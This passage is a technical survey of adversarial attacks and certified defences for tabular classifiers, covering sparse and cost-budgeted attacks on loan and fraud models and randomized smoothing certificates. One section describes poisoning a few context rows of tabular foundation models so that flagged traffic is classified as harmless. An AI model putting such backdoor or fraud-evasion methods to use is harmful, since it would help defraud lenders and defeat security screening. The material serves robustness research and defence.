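The attack by Mathov and colleagues adapts the Jacobian-based saliency map attack from image research. It assumes that the attacker has the target model's training data, and it works as follows:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate, a neural network that stands in for the target. Its first part, f, turns each row into a short list of numbers, and its training places rows with the same label close together and rows with different labels far apart. A one-layer classifier C then learns to predict the label from this list, so the surrogate's answer is C(f(x)).
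2. The attack computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to every column. It selects the mutable column with the largest gradient among those it hasn't selected yet.
3. An optimiser proposes new values for all the columns selected so far. It tries to make the surrogate wrong while keeping ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ small, so that the altered row stays close to the original in the surrogate's own representation.
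4. A projection replaces each proposed value with a legal value for its column.
5. The attack returns to step 2 and selects another column, until the surrogate's answer is wrong or no mutable columns are left.

Suppose the attack on a loan application first selects the number of dependants, which is 3. The optimiser changes it to 1.8, and the projection rounds this to 2. If the surrogate still predicts a default, the attack also selects income, and the optimiser adjusts both columns.

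The attack never drops a selected column, even if a later selection makes it unnecessary. The number of columns the attack changes is therefore only an upper bound on the number needed.

The procedure also doesn't meet the validity condition, because the projection checks each column separately. If the years of birth and death are both mutable, it can't prevent the death from preceding the birth. The distance in step 3 makes such rows less likely but doesn't rule them out. Mathov and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a proper way to evaluate whether their attack preserves dependencies.

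Mathov and colleagues number categories with consecutive integers, so the gradient in step 2 depends on an arbitrary order, a problem they point out in other attacks. They rely on f to learn what the categories mean.

They tested the attack on 500 rows from each of three datasets:

| | Credit risk | Intensive care | Lodging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Whether a client will repay | Whether a patient will die | The price of an Airbnb listing |
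| Columns | 52 | 126 | 157 |
| Immutable columns | 22 | 81 | 48 |
| Success on the surrogate | 98.2% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Columns changed, on average | 2.27 | 3.51 | 5.28 |
| Categorical columns among them | 1.60 | 1.80 | 4.33 |
| Success on three tree models | 35.9–38.3% | 20.4–27.0% | 14.4–21.4% |
| Success on tree models after adjustment | 42.2–47.5% | 36.3–60.5% | 29.8–32.9% |

For lodging, the model predicts the logarithm of the price, and an attack succeeds if the prediction is off by more than 0.75. If the logarithm is natural, the predicted price must be more than about twice or less than about half the true price.

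The averages cover only successful attacks, most of which changed just one or two columns. But the attack was allowed to change every mutable column (30 for credit risk, 45 for intensive care and 109 for lodging), so the 98.2% success rate is for that budget, not for k = 2. A measurement of sparse robustness would report the share of rows the attack can flip with at most one change, at most two, and so on.

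The results on tree models matter more for a bank because such models are common for tabular data. Mathov and colleagues tested the rows that fooled the surrogate on a decision tree, a random forest and a gradient boosting machine (a model that adds up many small trees). Most of the rows did not fool these models. The adjustment in the last row of the table replaces the gradient in step 2 with the target model's information gain, which measures how much each column contributes to the tree's splits. This raised the success rate in every case, most of all for the decision tree on the intensive-care data, where it rose from 23.6% to 60.5%. But the adjustment requires information from inside the target model, which an attacker who relies on a surrogate might not have.

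Mathov and colleagues conclude that models for heterogeneous tables are as susceptible to adversarial examples as models for images. Their results support this for the surrogate, a neural network to which the attacker has full access. The evidence for tree models is much weaker, but the failed transfers don't prove that trees are robust, because the attack never searched for rows that fool them directly. The 2020 work is best read as early evidence that changing a few columns can be enough to fool a model. Later attacks search against the target model directly and enforce rules that link columns.

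### The columns that image attacks leave alone

He and colleagues' benchmark tested five white-box attacks from image research on four models and eleven datasets. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) limit the largest change to any value. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, and PGD does the same from a random point near the original row. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack look for a perturbation with a small ℓ₂ length. The models were a logistic regression, a simple neural network and two transformers for tabular data. Three of the datasets mix numeric and categorical columns, and the other eight have only numeric columns.

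He and colleagues compared how many features the attacks change. They set ε to 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD, which let a value move by up to 30% of its column's range. On Electricity, one of the mixed datasets, FGSM and BIM changed 99% of the numeric columns in the neural networks' inputs but none of the one-hot positions. Results on the other mixed datasets were similar, and DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack also changed almost none of the categories. PGD, however, changed about half of the one-hot positions for every model and dataset.

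He and colleagues attribute this to most attacks' bias towards numeric features, and PGD's different behaviour to its projection step. There may be a simpler explanation. FGSM moves every value whose gradient isn't zero, so the gradient was probably zero at any position it left unchanged. This would happen if the network converts each one-hot group to a category number and looks that number up, because a small change to the group then has no effect.

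PGD's random start shifts every position before the attack computes any gradient. If the software then clips values to the range from 0 to 1, a position at 0 keeps an upward shift but loses a downward one, which would leave about half the positions changed. Clipping would also explain why FGSM and BIM changed 40% to 52% of the one-hot positions for logistic regression. That model multiplies each position by a weight, so the gradient is rarely zero, but about half the steps would move a value out of the range, and clipping would undo them.

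In either case, a changed position isn't a valid change of category if its new value is a fraction such as 0.2.

We can therefore infer little about robustness from the categories these attacks left unchanged. An applicant could still fool the model by claiming to have a permanent contract, a change these attacks don't test. The attack by Mathov and colleagues does change categories, and in their experiments most of the changed columns were categorical.

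Testing changes to categorical columns properly doesn't require gradients. The eight categorical columns of the Adult census data have 99 categories, so for any given row there are 99 − 8 = 91 ways to change one column and fewer than 4,000 ways to change two. A program can try them all to determine whether any of them flips the label.

On the numeric datasets, FGSM, BIM and PGD usually changed 80% to 100% of the columns. DeepFool was more selective. On Higgs, a particle physics dataset with 28 columns, it changed about five to seven columns on average. The Carlini and Wagner attack sometimes changed even fewer columns, but on some numeric datasets it barely outperformed random noise.

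Changing many columns also makes a row look unusual. He and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance to identify outliers among the altered Adult rows. Almost all the rows from FGSM, BIM and PGD were outliers, compared with 20% to 46% for DeepFool and 14% to 34% for the Carlini and Wagner attack. A bank that screens for unusual applications might therefore catch most of the rows from the first three attacks, even though those attacks generally had higher success rates.

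Under the benchmark's formula, an attack succeeds whenever the model misclassifies the altered row, even if it also misclassified the original. Logistic regression has an accuracy of 63.7% on Higgs, so its success rate would be about 36% without any attack.

He and colleagues also found that BIM became less successful against one of the transformers as the attack's budget grew. On a breast cancer dataset, success fell from about 35% to almost zero at the largest ε, and on another dataset it fell from 100% to about 40%. A larger budget still allows every smaller change, so the drop was a fault in the attack and not a sign that the model had become more robust. The attack had been taking steps that were too large, and the drop disappeared when He and colleagues reduced the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20.

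### Combining gradients with search

Constrained Adaptive Attack (Simonetto and colleagues, 2024) is designed for tables with dependencies. It runs a fast attack that uses gradients, then a slower one that doesn't. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes how both work.

The gradient attack, CAPGD, turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For the rule that nobody dies before being born, the penalty could be

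max(0, year of birth − year of death)

The attack subtracts the penalties from the model's loss and tries to increase the result, so it looks for rows that fool the model without breaking the rules. Each step is

xₜ₊₁ = R( Π( xₜ + ηₜ · sign(∇(L − sum of penalties)) ) )

Here L is the loss, and ηₜ is a step size that the attack adjusts as it runs. Π keeps the change within the budget, and R repairs the row so that it obeys the rules. Repairing the row at every step lets the search continue from a valid row, whereas the attacks that Silva and colleagues adapted repair it only at the end.

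The second attack, MOEVA, is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of altered rows, combines and modifies them, and selects the best by three criteria: how little confidence the model has in the correct label, how small the change is, and how well the row obeys the rules. MOEVA needs only the model's output, so it also works on decision trees.

CaFA, an attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, mines its constraints from a database. These are denial constraints, each of which forbids a certain combination of values, such as a year of death earlier than the year of birth. As Djilani and colleagues describe it, CaFA first creates an adversarial row with a version of PGD for tables and then projects the row onto these constraints. It also takes the attacker's effort into account. Djilani and colleagues report that CaFA achieved more feasible successes than earlier attacks while changing fewer features,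 and by smaller amounts.

Mining saves experts from writing the rules by hand, but not every pattern in the data is a real rule. If no applicant under 21 in the bank's records has a mortgage, a mining program may produce a rule that forbids such mortgages. An attack that follows this rule would miss valid rows and make the model appear safer than it is. If mining misses a real rule, the attack can use rows that can't exist, which makes the model appear less safe than it is. Mining can also be impractical. Djilani and colleagues left CaFA out of their experiments because its mining program can't handle the large number of constraints in their datasets.

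### Tests of tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many synthetic tables. To use one, a bank gives it the new application and a set of past applications with known outcomes, called the context. The model predicts the new application's outcome from the past ones without further training. TabPFN and TabICL are two of the best known.

Djilani and colleagues attacked both models and seven conventional ones on three datasets. The credit dataset has 28 columns and 9 rules constraining them, the phishing website dataset has 63 and 14, and the intensive care survival dataset has 186 and 31. The attacker knew the models' parameters and context, and could make changes of size up to ε = 0.5. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of positive-class rows that the model labelled correctly without an attack, after CAPGD alone, and after the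 full Constrained Adaptive Attack.

| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (version 2) | 59.7 / 22.4 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 47.6 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 49.2 / 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 18.5 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 82.9 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 38.2 / 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 / – / 10.3 | 97.4 / – / 16.3 | 80.4 / – / 35.7 |
| STG | 66.0 / 56.1 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 71.5 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 64.2 / 63.6 |

XGBoost consists of decision trees, so CAPGD can't attack it. STG is a neural network that learns to ignore some columns, and it withstood the full attack better than any other model on all three datasets.

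Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best conventional models. This holds for STG, but not for every conventional model. Under the full attack, TabPFN and TabICL did better than four of the seven conventional models on both the credit and the phishing data, and better than two on the intensive care data.

On phishing websites, TabICL seemed fairly robust to the gradient attack, still classifying 82.9% of the rows correctly. After the full attack, which adds the search, it classified only 20.2% correctly.

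The figures in the table are upper limits on the models' robustness to this attacker, because even the full attack misses some adversarial rows. When Djilani and colleagues ran MOEVA for 200 iterations instead of 50, the accuracy of both foundation models on phishing websites fell by more than half. On the credit data, rows created to fool a different network reduced TabICL's accuracy to 8.8%, slightly below the 10.2% from the direct attack.

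As with images, a defence can look effective only because the attack against it is weak. Djilani and colleagues replaced rows in the context with adversarial versions that kept their correct labels. When they created these rows with CAPGD, TabPFN's accuracy on phishing websites rose from 47.6% to 94.7% under CAPGD, but only from 25.2% to 25.9% under the full attack. Creating the rows with the full attack raised accuracy under that attack to 69.4%.

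None of these figures measures sparse robustness. The budget limits the size of the change but not the number of columns, so an attacker could alter every mutable column slightly. It also prevents a large change to any single column, which a sparse attack would allow. STG may not keep its lead under sparse attacks. When a model ignores many columns, an attacker has fewer places to make small changes, but the model may depend more heavily on each column it uses.

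*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer TabPFN-2.5, along with TabICL and XGBoost. Its two datasets describe network traffic, with 75 and 114 numeric columns. The attack could change every column by up to ε standard deviations, with ε between 0.05 and 0.50. This is an ℓ∞ budget, so the experiment doesn't measure robustness to sparse attacks. The attack also ignores dependencies between columns and doesn't keep immutable columns fixed. Nassiri and colleagues caution that the altered rows may not represent traffic that could exist.

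Nassiri and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only the model's predicted probabilities. The attacker trains a surrogate network to imitate these, runs a form of PGD against the surrogate and submits the altered inputs to the real model. As a control, Nassiri and colleagues added random noise within the same limit, ε. For XGBoost on the dataset with 114 columns, at ε = 0.50, the attack changed 64.7% of the originally correct predictions and random noise changed 26.1%.

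Against TabICL on the 75-column dataset, the attack changed 35.1 percentage points more of the predictions than the noise control did at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.50 the difference was only 0.6 points, because noise alone did almost as much damage. On the other dataset, the difference grew with ε, from 0.1 to 51.4 points. A high success rate can therefore mean that a model is sensitive to almost any change rather than that the attack is good at finding harmful ones. The equivalent control for a sparse attack would write random permitted values into k randomly chosen columns.

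Nassiri and colleagues come closer to a sparse attack in a separate backdoor experiment. They set selected columns to 10 standard deviations above the mean in a few context rows and labelled those rows harmless. When they made the same change to malicious traffic, the foundation models usually classified it as harmless too. On the dataset with 75 columns, changing ten of the 2,000 context rows in this way gave success rates of 95.9% against TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% against TabICL. XGBoost, which they had trained on clean rows, never classified the altered traffic as harmless. They also tried other strengths and other columns, some chosen at random, but a sparse attacker would search for the values and columns that do the most damage.

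## What a count of changed features leaves out

A budget of k features doesn't account for the size of each change or how difficult or expensive it is to make. The usual definition of robustness also assumes that the right answer stays the same however the attacker changes the row. These simplifications are sometimes harmless, but they can be badly misleading.

### The price of each change

A criminal disguising a fraudulent payment might change the device, the email address or the card. Kireev and colleagues estimate that faking another type of device costs $0.10, because software can do it. An address at another email provider costs $0.20, because registering one takes some time, and a card of another type costs about $20 on darknet markets.

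| Changes | ℓ₀ count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 1 | $0.10 |
| Email provider | 1 | $0.20 |
| Device and email provider | 2 | $0.30 |
| Card | 1 | $20.00 |
| Card and email provider | 2 | $20.20 |
| All three | 3 | $20.30 |

An attacker limited to one changed feature (k = 1) can replace the card for $20 but can't make both cheap changes for $0.30. A $1 spending limit would instead allow both cheap changes and rule out replacing the card.

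Kireev and colleagues therefore limit the attacker's spending, which we can write as B. The cost of turning x into x′ is a sum over the columns:

c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x′₁) + c₂(x₂, x′₂) + … + c_d(x_d, x′_d)

Leaving a column unchanged costs nothing. Raising a value may cost more than lowering it, whereas an ordinary distance is the same in both directions. The attack succeeds if it finds a permitted row x′ that the model labels differently from x, with c(x, x′) ≤ B.

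If every change costs p, the total cost is p times the ℓ₀ count, and a budget of B covers changes to B/p features, rounded down. A sparse attack is therefore the special case where all changes cost the same. If the cost depends on the column but not on the new value, as in the table above, the total is a weighted count of changed features.

Attackers also differ in how much they can gain. Kireev and colleagues define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, g(x′) − c(x, x′), and consider an attacker who goes ahead only if the utility is at least τ. If the changes don't affect the gain, each row has its own budget, B(x) = g(x) − τ. A criminal who wants a profit of at least $5 would spend up to $1,995 to disguise a $2,000 payment. For a $12 payment, the limit would be $7, which isn't enough to buy a card.

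One defence of the ℓ₀ count is that its guarantees can be converted into money. An attack that changes more than k features costs at least as much as the k + 1 cheapest changes together, so a guarantee for k features covers every attacker who has less than that amount. In the payment example, a guarantee for one feature covers everyone with less than $0.30, and a guarantee for two covers everyone with less than $20.30. The conversion needs only a lower limit on each price. But it can require more robustness than necessary, because the model has to resist attacks that use a new card even if the bank is worried only about attackers with $1.

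### Attacking and defending with a price list

To find affordable attacks, Kireev and colleagues treat every permitted row as a point in a network and link rows that differ in exactly one feature. They limit numeric columns to a grid of values. Starting from the original row, the search compares all linked rows within the budget and moves to the one that raises the model's score most per dollar. It then repeats this step from the new row. Suppose a new device raises the score by 0.02 for $0.10 and a new card raises it by 0.40 for $20. The search changes the device first, because the device adds 0.2 per dollar and the card adds 0.02.

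This greedy search can miss cheaper attacks. On the payment data, the attacks it found had the same median cost as those found by an exact search, but their mean cost was 1.8 times as high, and a few cost over 100 times the minimum.

In the payment data, which contains about 600,000 transactions, an attacker with $10 can afford to change only the device and the email provider. With that budget, the search succeeded on 45.3% of the correctly classified payments, averaged over three types of model. With $30, enough for all three changes, it succeeded on 56.6%. Two changes costing $0.30 therefore accounted for most of the successes. Kireev and colleagues also list 68.2% for a search without any limit, which is odd because a $30 limit already allows every change. Wider searches without a limit reached only about 56%, so the extra money probably doesn't explain the higher figure.

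Results varied widely between models. Nearly every attack on TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, succeeded, with an average profit of $125. On a second dataset, with about 300,000 home-loan applications, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000, but this counts the whole loan as the attacker's gain.

The defence is adversarial training within a cost budget. To make training fast enough, Kireev and colleagues replace the real options with a convex set, a weighted version of the ℓ₁ ball, which allows half a change of category at half the price. Half a card therefore costs $10, although nobody can buy one. This may explain part of the accuracy lost to the defence. On the payment data, accuracy fell from 77% without the defence to 73% after training against a $1 budget and 69% after training against a $10 budget, even though real attackers with $1 and $10 have the same options.

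A model trained against attacks with a $30 budget was 66% accurate. A model that ignored all three changeable columns reached 68.5%, and an attacker who controls only those columns can't influence it. In this case the bank would do better to drop the columns than to train a model to withstand changes to them.

Training against a fixed budget also protects small and large loans equally. On the home-loan data, it hardly reduced the profit of attackers who adjust their spending to the gain, and at one of the budgets tested their profit rose. Training with a separate budget for each row worked better. With τ set to $1 million, it cut the attackers' success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy.

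Kireev and colleagues name dependence on the price list as their main limitation, since the defender has to estimate the attacker's costs, budget and gains. An ℓ₀ budget needs no price list, but it weights all features equally, which is off by a factor of 200 for the payment data.

Another way to set costs is to ask people who investigate fraud. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, interviewed experts on card fraud and used a scale on which the costs of all the changes add up to 100. Disguising the network connection costs 3, faking the location 4, and switching to a different card 49. A card switch replaces many columns at once, and the model's roughly 250 computed features, such as the number of payments with this card in the last 24 hours, change with it. The cost of 49 covers the whole switch, however many columns it affects.

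### Limits on size as well as number

Melo and colleagues also give larger changes a larger penalty. The penalty for changing a payment's amount rises with the logarithm of the factor by which it changes, so doubling $50 carries the same penalty as doubling $500. They reason that unusual amounts take trial and error, and each error may get a card blocked.

Even without a measure of how hard each feature is to change, one can still report both how many features changed and by how much. *CaFA* (2025), which introduced the attack of the same name, measures the share of features that an attack changes and the largest change in standardised units. Its successful and feasible attacks changed 15–30% of the features on average. Some competing attacks did well on one measure and poorly on the other.

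A certificate can also have two budgets, one allowing at most k categories to change and the other limiting the Euclidean length of the numeric change to ε. This suits a table in which numbers drift slightly but categories can change completely.

A guarantee against changes of category and a separate guarantee against numeric changes don't guarantee robustness to both at once. Suppose an applicant's linear score is 1.8 above the decision boundary. The two most damaging changes of category lower it by 0.9 and 0.5. The weights of the numeric columns have a Euclidean length of 0.6, so a numeric change of length ε lowers the score by up to 0.6ε. On their own, two changes of category can't flip the applicant's label, and neither can a numeric change shorter than 3.0. But after the two most damaging changes of category, the score is only 0.4 above the boundary, and a numeric change of length 0.67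 is enough to flip the label.

Most models have no such simple formula. Randomised smoothing avoids the need for one by adding random noise to a row x many times, running the model on each noisy copy, and returning the most frequent label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the correct label. The certificate uses the lowest probability of that label that any classifier with the same p at x could give to noisy copies of the altered row x′. If this is above one half, the label can't change.

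For numeric columns with Gaussian noise, the lowest possible value is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 1, it stays above one half for every ε below 1.28.

Categorical features need a different kind of noise. Suppose a contract feature has four types, and the noise keeps the original entry with probability 0.75 and otherwise draws one of the four at random. A noisy copy of "temporary" still reads "temporary" with probability 0.8125 and reads "permanent" with probability 0.0625. If the attacker changes the entry to "permanent", these two probabilities swap. In the worst case, the model is right mainly on copies that the swap makes rare. The certificate then holds under this one change only if p, the probability that the model classifies a noisy copy correctly,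 exceeds 25/26, or about 96%.

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) gave the first joint certificates of this kind, for models that average many one-split trees. The method adds noise only to the numeric columns and computes the noise's effect exactly. For the categorical columns, it finds the largest possible effect of each column and adds up the k largest, as one does for a linear score.

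Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, add noise to both categorical and numerical columns and don't restrict the type of model. For each possible noisy copy, they divide its probability after the attack by its probability before. This ratio is the product of one factor for the categories and one for the numbers. The worst classifier is correct exactly where the ratio is below some threshold, which a computer can find by repeatedly halving an interval. Because p, the probability that the model classifies a noisy copy correctly, is estimated from random samples, the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, 99% in most of their experiments.

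Delattre and colleagues tested the method on the Adult census data with a linear support vector machine. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test rows with a correct and certified label. With no category changed, it was over 30% at a numeric radius of 1.9. When the attacker could change two categories, no row had a certificate beyond 0.75. They call this a sanity check. It doesn't show that attacks exist beyond 0.75, because a certificate gives only a lower bound on the numeric change an attack needs.

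The radius is measured in standard deviations. If the change is spread evenly over Adult's six numeric columns, a radius of 1.9 allows about 0.78 standard deviations in each, and a radius of 0.75 allows about 0.31. An attacker could also put the whole change into one column.

Such limits are of little use against somebody who can write any number. If incomes have a standard deviation of $15,000, a radius of 1.9 covers lies of up to $28,500 when only income is changed. An applicant who earns $29,500 can claim $60,000 as easily as $58,000, but the larger lie falls outside the guarantee. The bank needs either a guarantee that holds for arbitrary values or a payslip check that enforces the limit. Without such a check, a numeric radius is better suited to rounding, outdated records and sensor drift than to lies.

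### False reports and real changes

Suppose an applicant's recorded income rises from $29,500 to $60,000. If the applicant lied, their ability to repay hasn't changed, so the true label is still "will default". If they found a better job, the true label may now be "will repay", in which case a good model should change its answer. The usual formula for robust error keeps the original label y in both cases, so it would count that change as a mistake.

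Some real changes to a feature don't change the true label. Kireev and colleagues mention applicants who have a car transferred into their name while the bank considers the loan and then return it. The record is accurate at the time, but the applicant is no more likely to repay. Kireev and colleagues count any affordable change that gets the attacker the desired result as a threat, whether or not the true label changes. This makes sense for a fraudster with a new email address. For home loans, though, the changeable features include income, and an applicant who really earns more may deserve the loan.

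The model can't distinguish a liar from an honest applicant when both submit the same row. Ignoring the income column would protect the bank from false incomes, but it would also discard true ones. If 1,000 people state an income of $60,000 and 30 of them lie, the model would lose correct information about the other 970.

How much accuracy such protection costs depends on the other columns. Suppose the attacker can write any value into column i. To withstand this, the model has to give the same label to all rows that agree in every other column. The rows that it classifies correctly despite the attack must then all have that label. A second model, which never sees column i and simply returns this label, would classify the same rows correctly. Therefore

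accuracy under arbitrary changes to column i ≤ accuracy of the best model without column i

The same argument works for any set of k columns. A sparse attacker can choose any such set, so the one that hurts most to lose determines the limit.

An extreme case is a column that decides the true label by itself. Suppose a law bars everyone under 18 from borrowing, and a model has to predict who is eligible. Without an attacker, a model that uses the age column is always right. But if half the applicants are under 18 and the other columns reveal nothing about age, the best model without the age column is right only half the time, so no model can do better than that when an attacker can change one column. Better training can't raise this limit, so the lender has to check applicants' ages.

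The experiments by Kireev and colleagues give an idea of how much this matters in practice. They hid every changeable column and trained the models again:

| Task | Accuracy with all columns | Accuracy without changeable columns |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Detecting payment fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Predicting home-loan defaults | 68.0% | 55.6% |

The last column estimates the best possible accuracy against an attacker who can freely change all of those columns. For bots, protecting against this attacker barely lowers accuracy. For home loans, it leaves a model only slightly better than guessing, which scored 50.1%. These are estimates because a better model might exist. An attacker limited to a few columns may also do less damage.

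### When a robust model can exist

Redundancy between columns makes robustness possible. Suppose one applicant who repays and one who defaults differ only in income and contract type. An attacker could give the first applicant the second one's income, or give the second applicant the first one's contract type. Both attacks produce the same row, so the model must get one of them wrong. For the model to classify both applicants correctly when an attacker can change one column, their rows have to differ in at least three columns, and when an attacker can change k columns, in at least 2k + 1.

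If rows with different labels always differ in at least 2k + 1 features, returning the label of the closest original row gives every altered row the correct label. An altered row is at most k changes from its original and at least k + 1 from every row with another label.

Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, prove a version that tolerates exceptions. Suppose each class has a core set that contains at least a share 1 − δ of its inputs, and at most a share γ of its inputs lie within 2k changes of another class's core. Then a classifier exists whose robust error against k changes is at most δ + γ. In the age example, a single change can turn an adult's row into a minor's, so the condition fails even for k = 1. If three independent registers each recorded whether the applicant is an adult, a majority vote would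 still be correct after one entry was falsified.

Pal and colleagues also prove a condition that every robust classifier implies. If all d features range from 0 to 1 and the robust error is at most δ, then for at least one class, a share 1 − δ of its inputs must fit into a region with volume at most

C · exp(−k²/d)

The whole domain has volume 1, and the constant C is 1/(1 − V), where V is the volume of the region in which the classifier returns that class. Real photographs plausibly meet such a condition, because a random grid of pixels almost never looks like a photograph.

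This second result rules out little at small budgets. If V is one half, C is 2, and the bound falls below 1 only when k reaches 24 for an image of 784 pixels, or 4 for a table of 14 numeric columns. At smaller values of k, any data would satisfy the bound. Volume also has no natural meaning for categorical columns. The first result, which counts how many columns separate the classes, applies to any mixture of column types and is more useful for tables.

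Pal and colleagues used the theory to develop a classifier made of labelled boxes, each with a permitted range for every feature. A row's distance to a box is the number of features outside their ranges, and the row gets the label of the closest box. Suppose a loan application lies inside a "will repay" box and has five columns outside the ranges of the nearest "will default" box. Changing one column alters each distance by at most 1, so two changes can't flip the label. Boxes would suit numeric columns such as age and income, but the experiments used only small greyscale images.

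### Models that ignore real changes

A model can be robust in this sense and still be wrong because it fails to react to changes that matter for the task. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this excessive invariance. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether defences against adversarial examples make this invariance worse.

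Researchers altered 100 handwritten digits so that people would see a different digit. For each one, they looked for a training image of another digit that differed in as few pixels as possible after small rotations and shifts, and copied over some of the differing pixels. For 55 of the 100 images, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The successful changes affected 25.9 pixels on average, about 3% of the image.

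An undefended network agreed with the judges on 80% of the images whose label had changed. A model designed to withstand ℓ₀ attacks agreed on 38%, although both models agreed with the judges on 99% of unaltered images. The defended model kept returning the old label, which would have counted as a success under the standard formula for robust error.

Certificates have the same weakness. One model was proven to have at least 87% of its test predictions correct and unable to change if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 of its range. Tramèr and colleagues altered 50 digits by hand within this limit, and the model disagreed with the human judges on 88% of them. The proof was still correct, but it guaranteed only that the predictions would stay the same, even when the edits had changed which digit people saw.

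A bank could have this problem without noticing it. Suppose people with high incomes in its archive usually also own homes, have permanent contracts and hold several credit cards. A model could ignore income and take a majority vote of the other three columns. It would do well on past applications and withstand any single false entry. But it would approve a homeowner with a permanent contract whose income has just collapsed. The archive contains few such people, so ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the mistake.

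No simple distance avoids this problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, for any input x, every input with the same true label is closer to x than any input with a different label. With such a distance, one could label any new input correctly by finding its closest labelled example, so constructing the distance is as hard as solving the classification task. This applies to the ℓ₀ count and also to a list of prices for changing each feature, because the cheapest change may be the one that alters the true label.

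But the bank wants this kind of invariance to false reports. A lie about income, however large, doesn't change whether the applicant will repay, so it shouldn't change the model's prediction. The objection applies when the facts behind the row change. Testing a model on such changes requires new labels for the altered rows, from experts or from later outcomes.

### Matching the threat model to the attacker

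| Threat model | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At most k columns, any values | Each column takes a separate action of similar cost, values go unchecked, and the true label stays the same | Hacked sensors that each fill one column |
| Total cost at most B | Costs differ, and the defender can put a lower limit on each | Fraud with fake devices and stolen cards |
| Profit at least τ | The defender can also estimate the gain from each attack | Payments ranging from $10 to $10,000 |
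| At most k categories, numeric change at most ε | Categories can change freely, but something keeps numeric errors small | Miscoded job titles alongside rounded incomes |
| New true label for each altered row | People can change the facts that the columns describe | Borrowers who pay off a debt before applying |

A single application form may need several of these measures. An applicant can make up a phone number for free, would have to buy a forged diploma, and can actually pay off a debt. A bank could count false entries in the fields it never checks, measure forgeries by how much they cost, and let the model's output change when a debt has actually been paid off.

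## Guarantees stated as a number of features

If a bank assumes an attacker can falsify any two columns of a loan application, it needs a proof that no two false entries can change the model's answer. Exact verifiers such as FocusBranch try to prove this kind of guarantee for a trained network, one image at a time. Other methods design the model to make the proof simple, by taking a vote among many predictions and limiting how many votes a single feature can influence.

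### Voting with most features hidden

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide most of the input before classifying it. Their method, randomized ablation, is a form of randomised smoothing with three steps:

1. Pick e of the d features at random, keep their values, and replace every other value with a mark that means "hidden".
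2. Let a base classifier, trained on inputs of this kind, label the resulting copy.
3. Repeat this many times and return the most frequent label.

The mark for a hidden value has to differ from every real value, so that a hidden income isn't mistaken for an income of zero. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the method doubles the number of input values to do this.

Suppose an attacker changes k features. We can pair each copy of the original row with the copy of the altered row that keeps the same e features. If none of the kept features is among the k changed ones, the two copies are identical and get the same label. Write C(d, e) for the number of ways to choose e features out of d. Of these choices, C(d − k, e) avoid all the changed features, so the attacker can influence at most this share of the copies:

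Δ = 1 − C(d − k, e) / C(d, e)

In the worst case, every one of these copies switches from the correct label to the same wrong one. If the correct label had a share p of the votes before the attack, it has at least p − Δ afterwards. It therefore keeps its majority if

p > 1/2 + Δ

For the loan application with five columns, the condition looks like this:

| Columns kept | Share needed against one false column | Share needed against two |
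|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.7 | above 0.9 |
| 2 | above 0.9 | impossible |
| 3 | impossible | impossible |

"Impossible" means that the required share is 1 or more, so even a unanimous vote would not be enough.

The formula depends on the number of changed features, k, but not on which ones they are or what values they take, so one calculation covers every set of k features.

The remaining difficulty is finding p. With five columns and one kept, there are only five copies, so the bank can classify them all. With 1,024 pixels and 15 kept, there are about 10³³ copies, so the method classifies a random sample of up to 100,000 and calculates a lower limit for p. The guarantee can then fail if the sample is misleading. Hammoudeh and Lowd set the probability of this to 0.01% in their experiments.

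On MNIST, Levine and Feizi report a median certificate of 8 pixels, compared with 4 for a method that replaces values with random ones instead of hiding them. On ImageNet, their median was 16 pixels, compared with 1 for the other method. When they attacked their MNIST classifier, it withstood changes to a median of 31 pixels, so its real robustness probably lies between 8 and 31 pixels.

When there are more than two labels, the correct one can win without a majority. The attack can take at most Δ from its share of the votes and add at most Δ to the runner-up's, so the prediction cannot change if the gap between the two shares exceeds 2Δ. Suppose 60% of the copies vote "dog", 5% vote "cat", and the other labels get less. If each copy keeps 15 of 1,024 pixels, the majority rule certifies this prediction against 7 changed pixels, and the gap rule certifies it against 21.

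Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, refine the gap rule slightly and prove that any further improvement would need more information about the base classifier than the shares. For any number of changed features above what the refined rule certifies, some base classifier has the same shares on the original input but loses or ties the vote after the attack.

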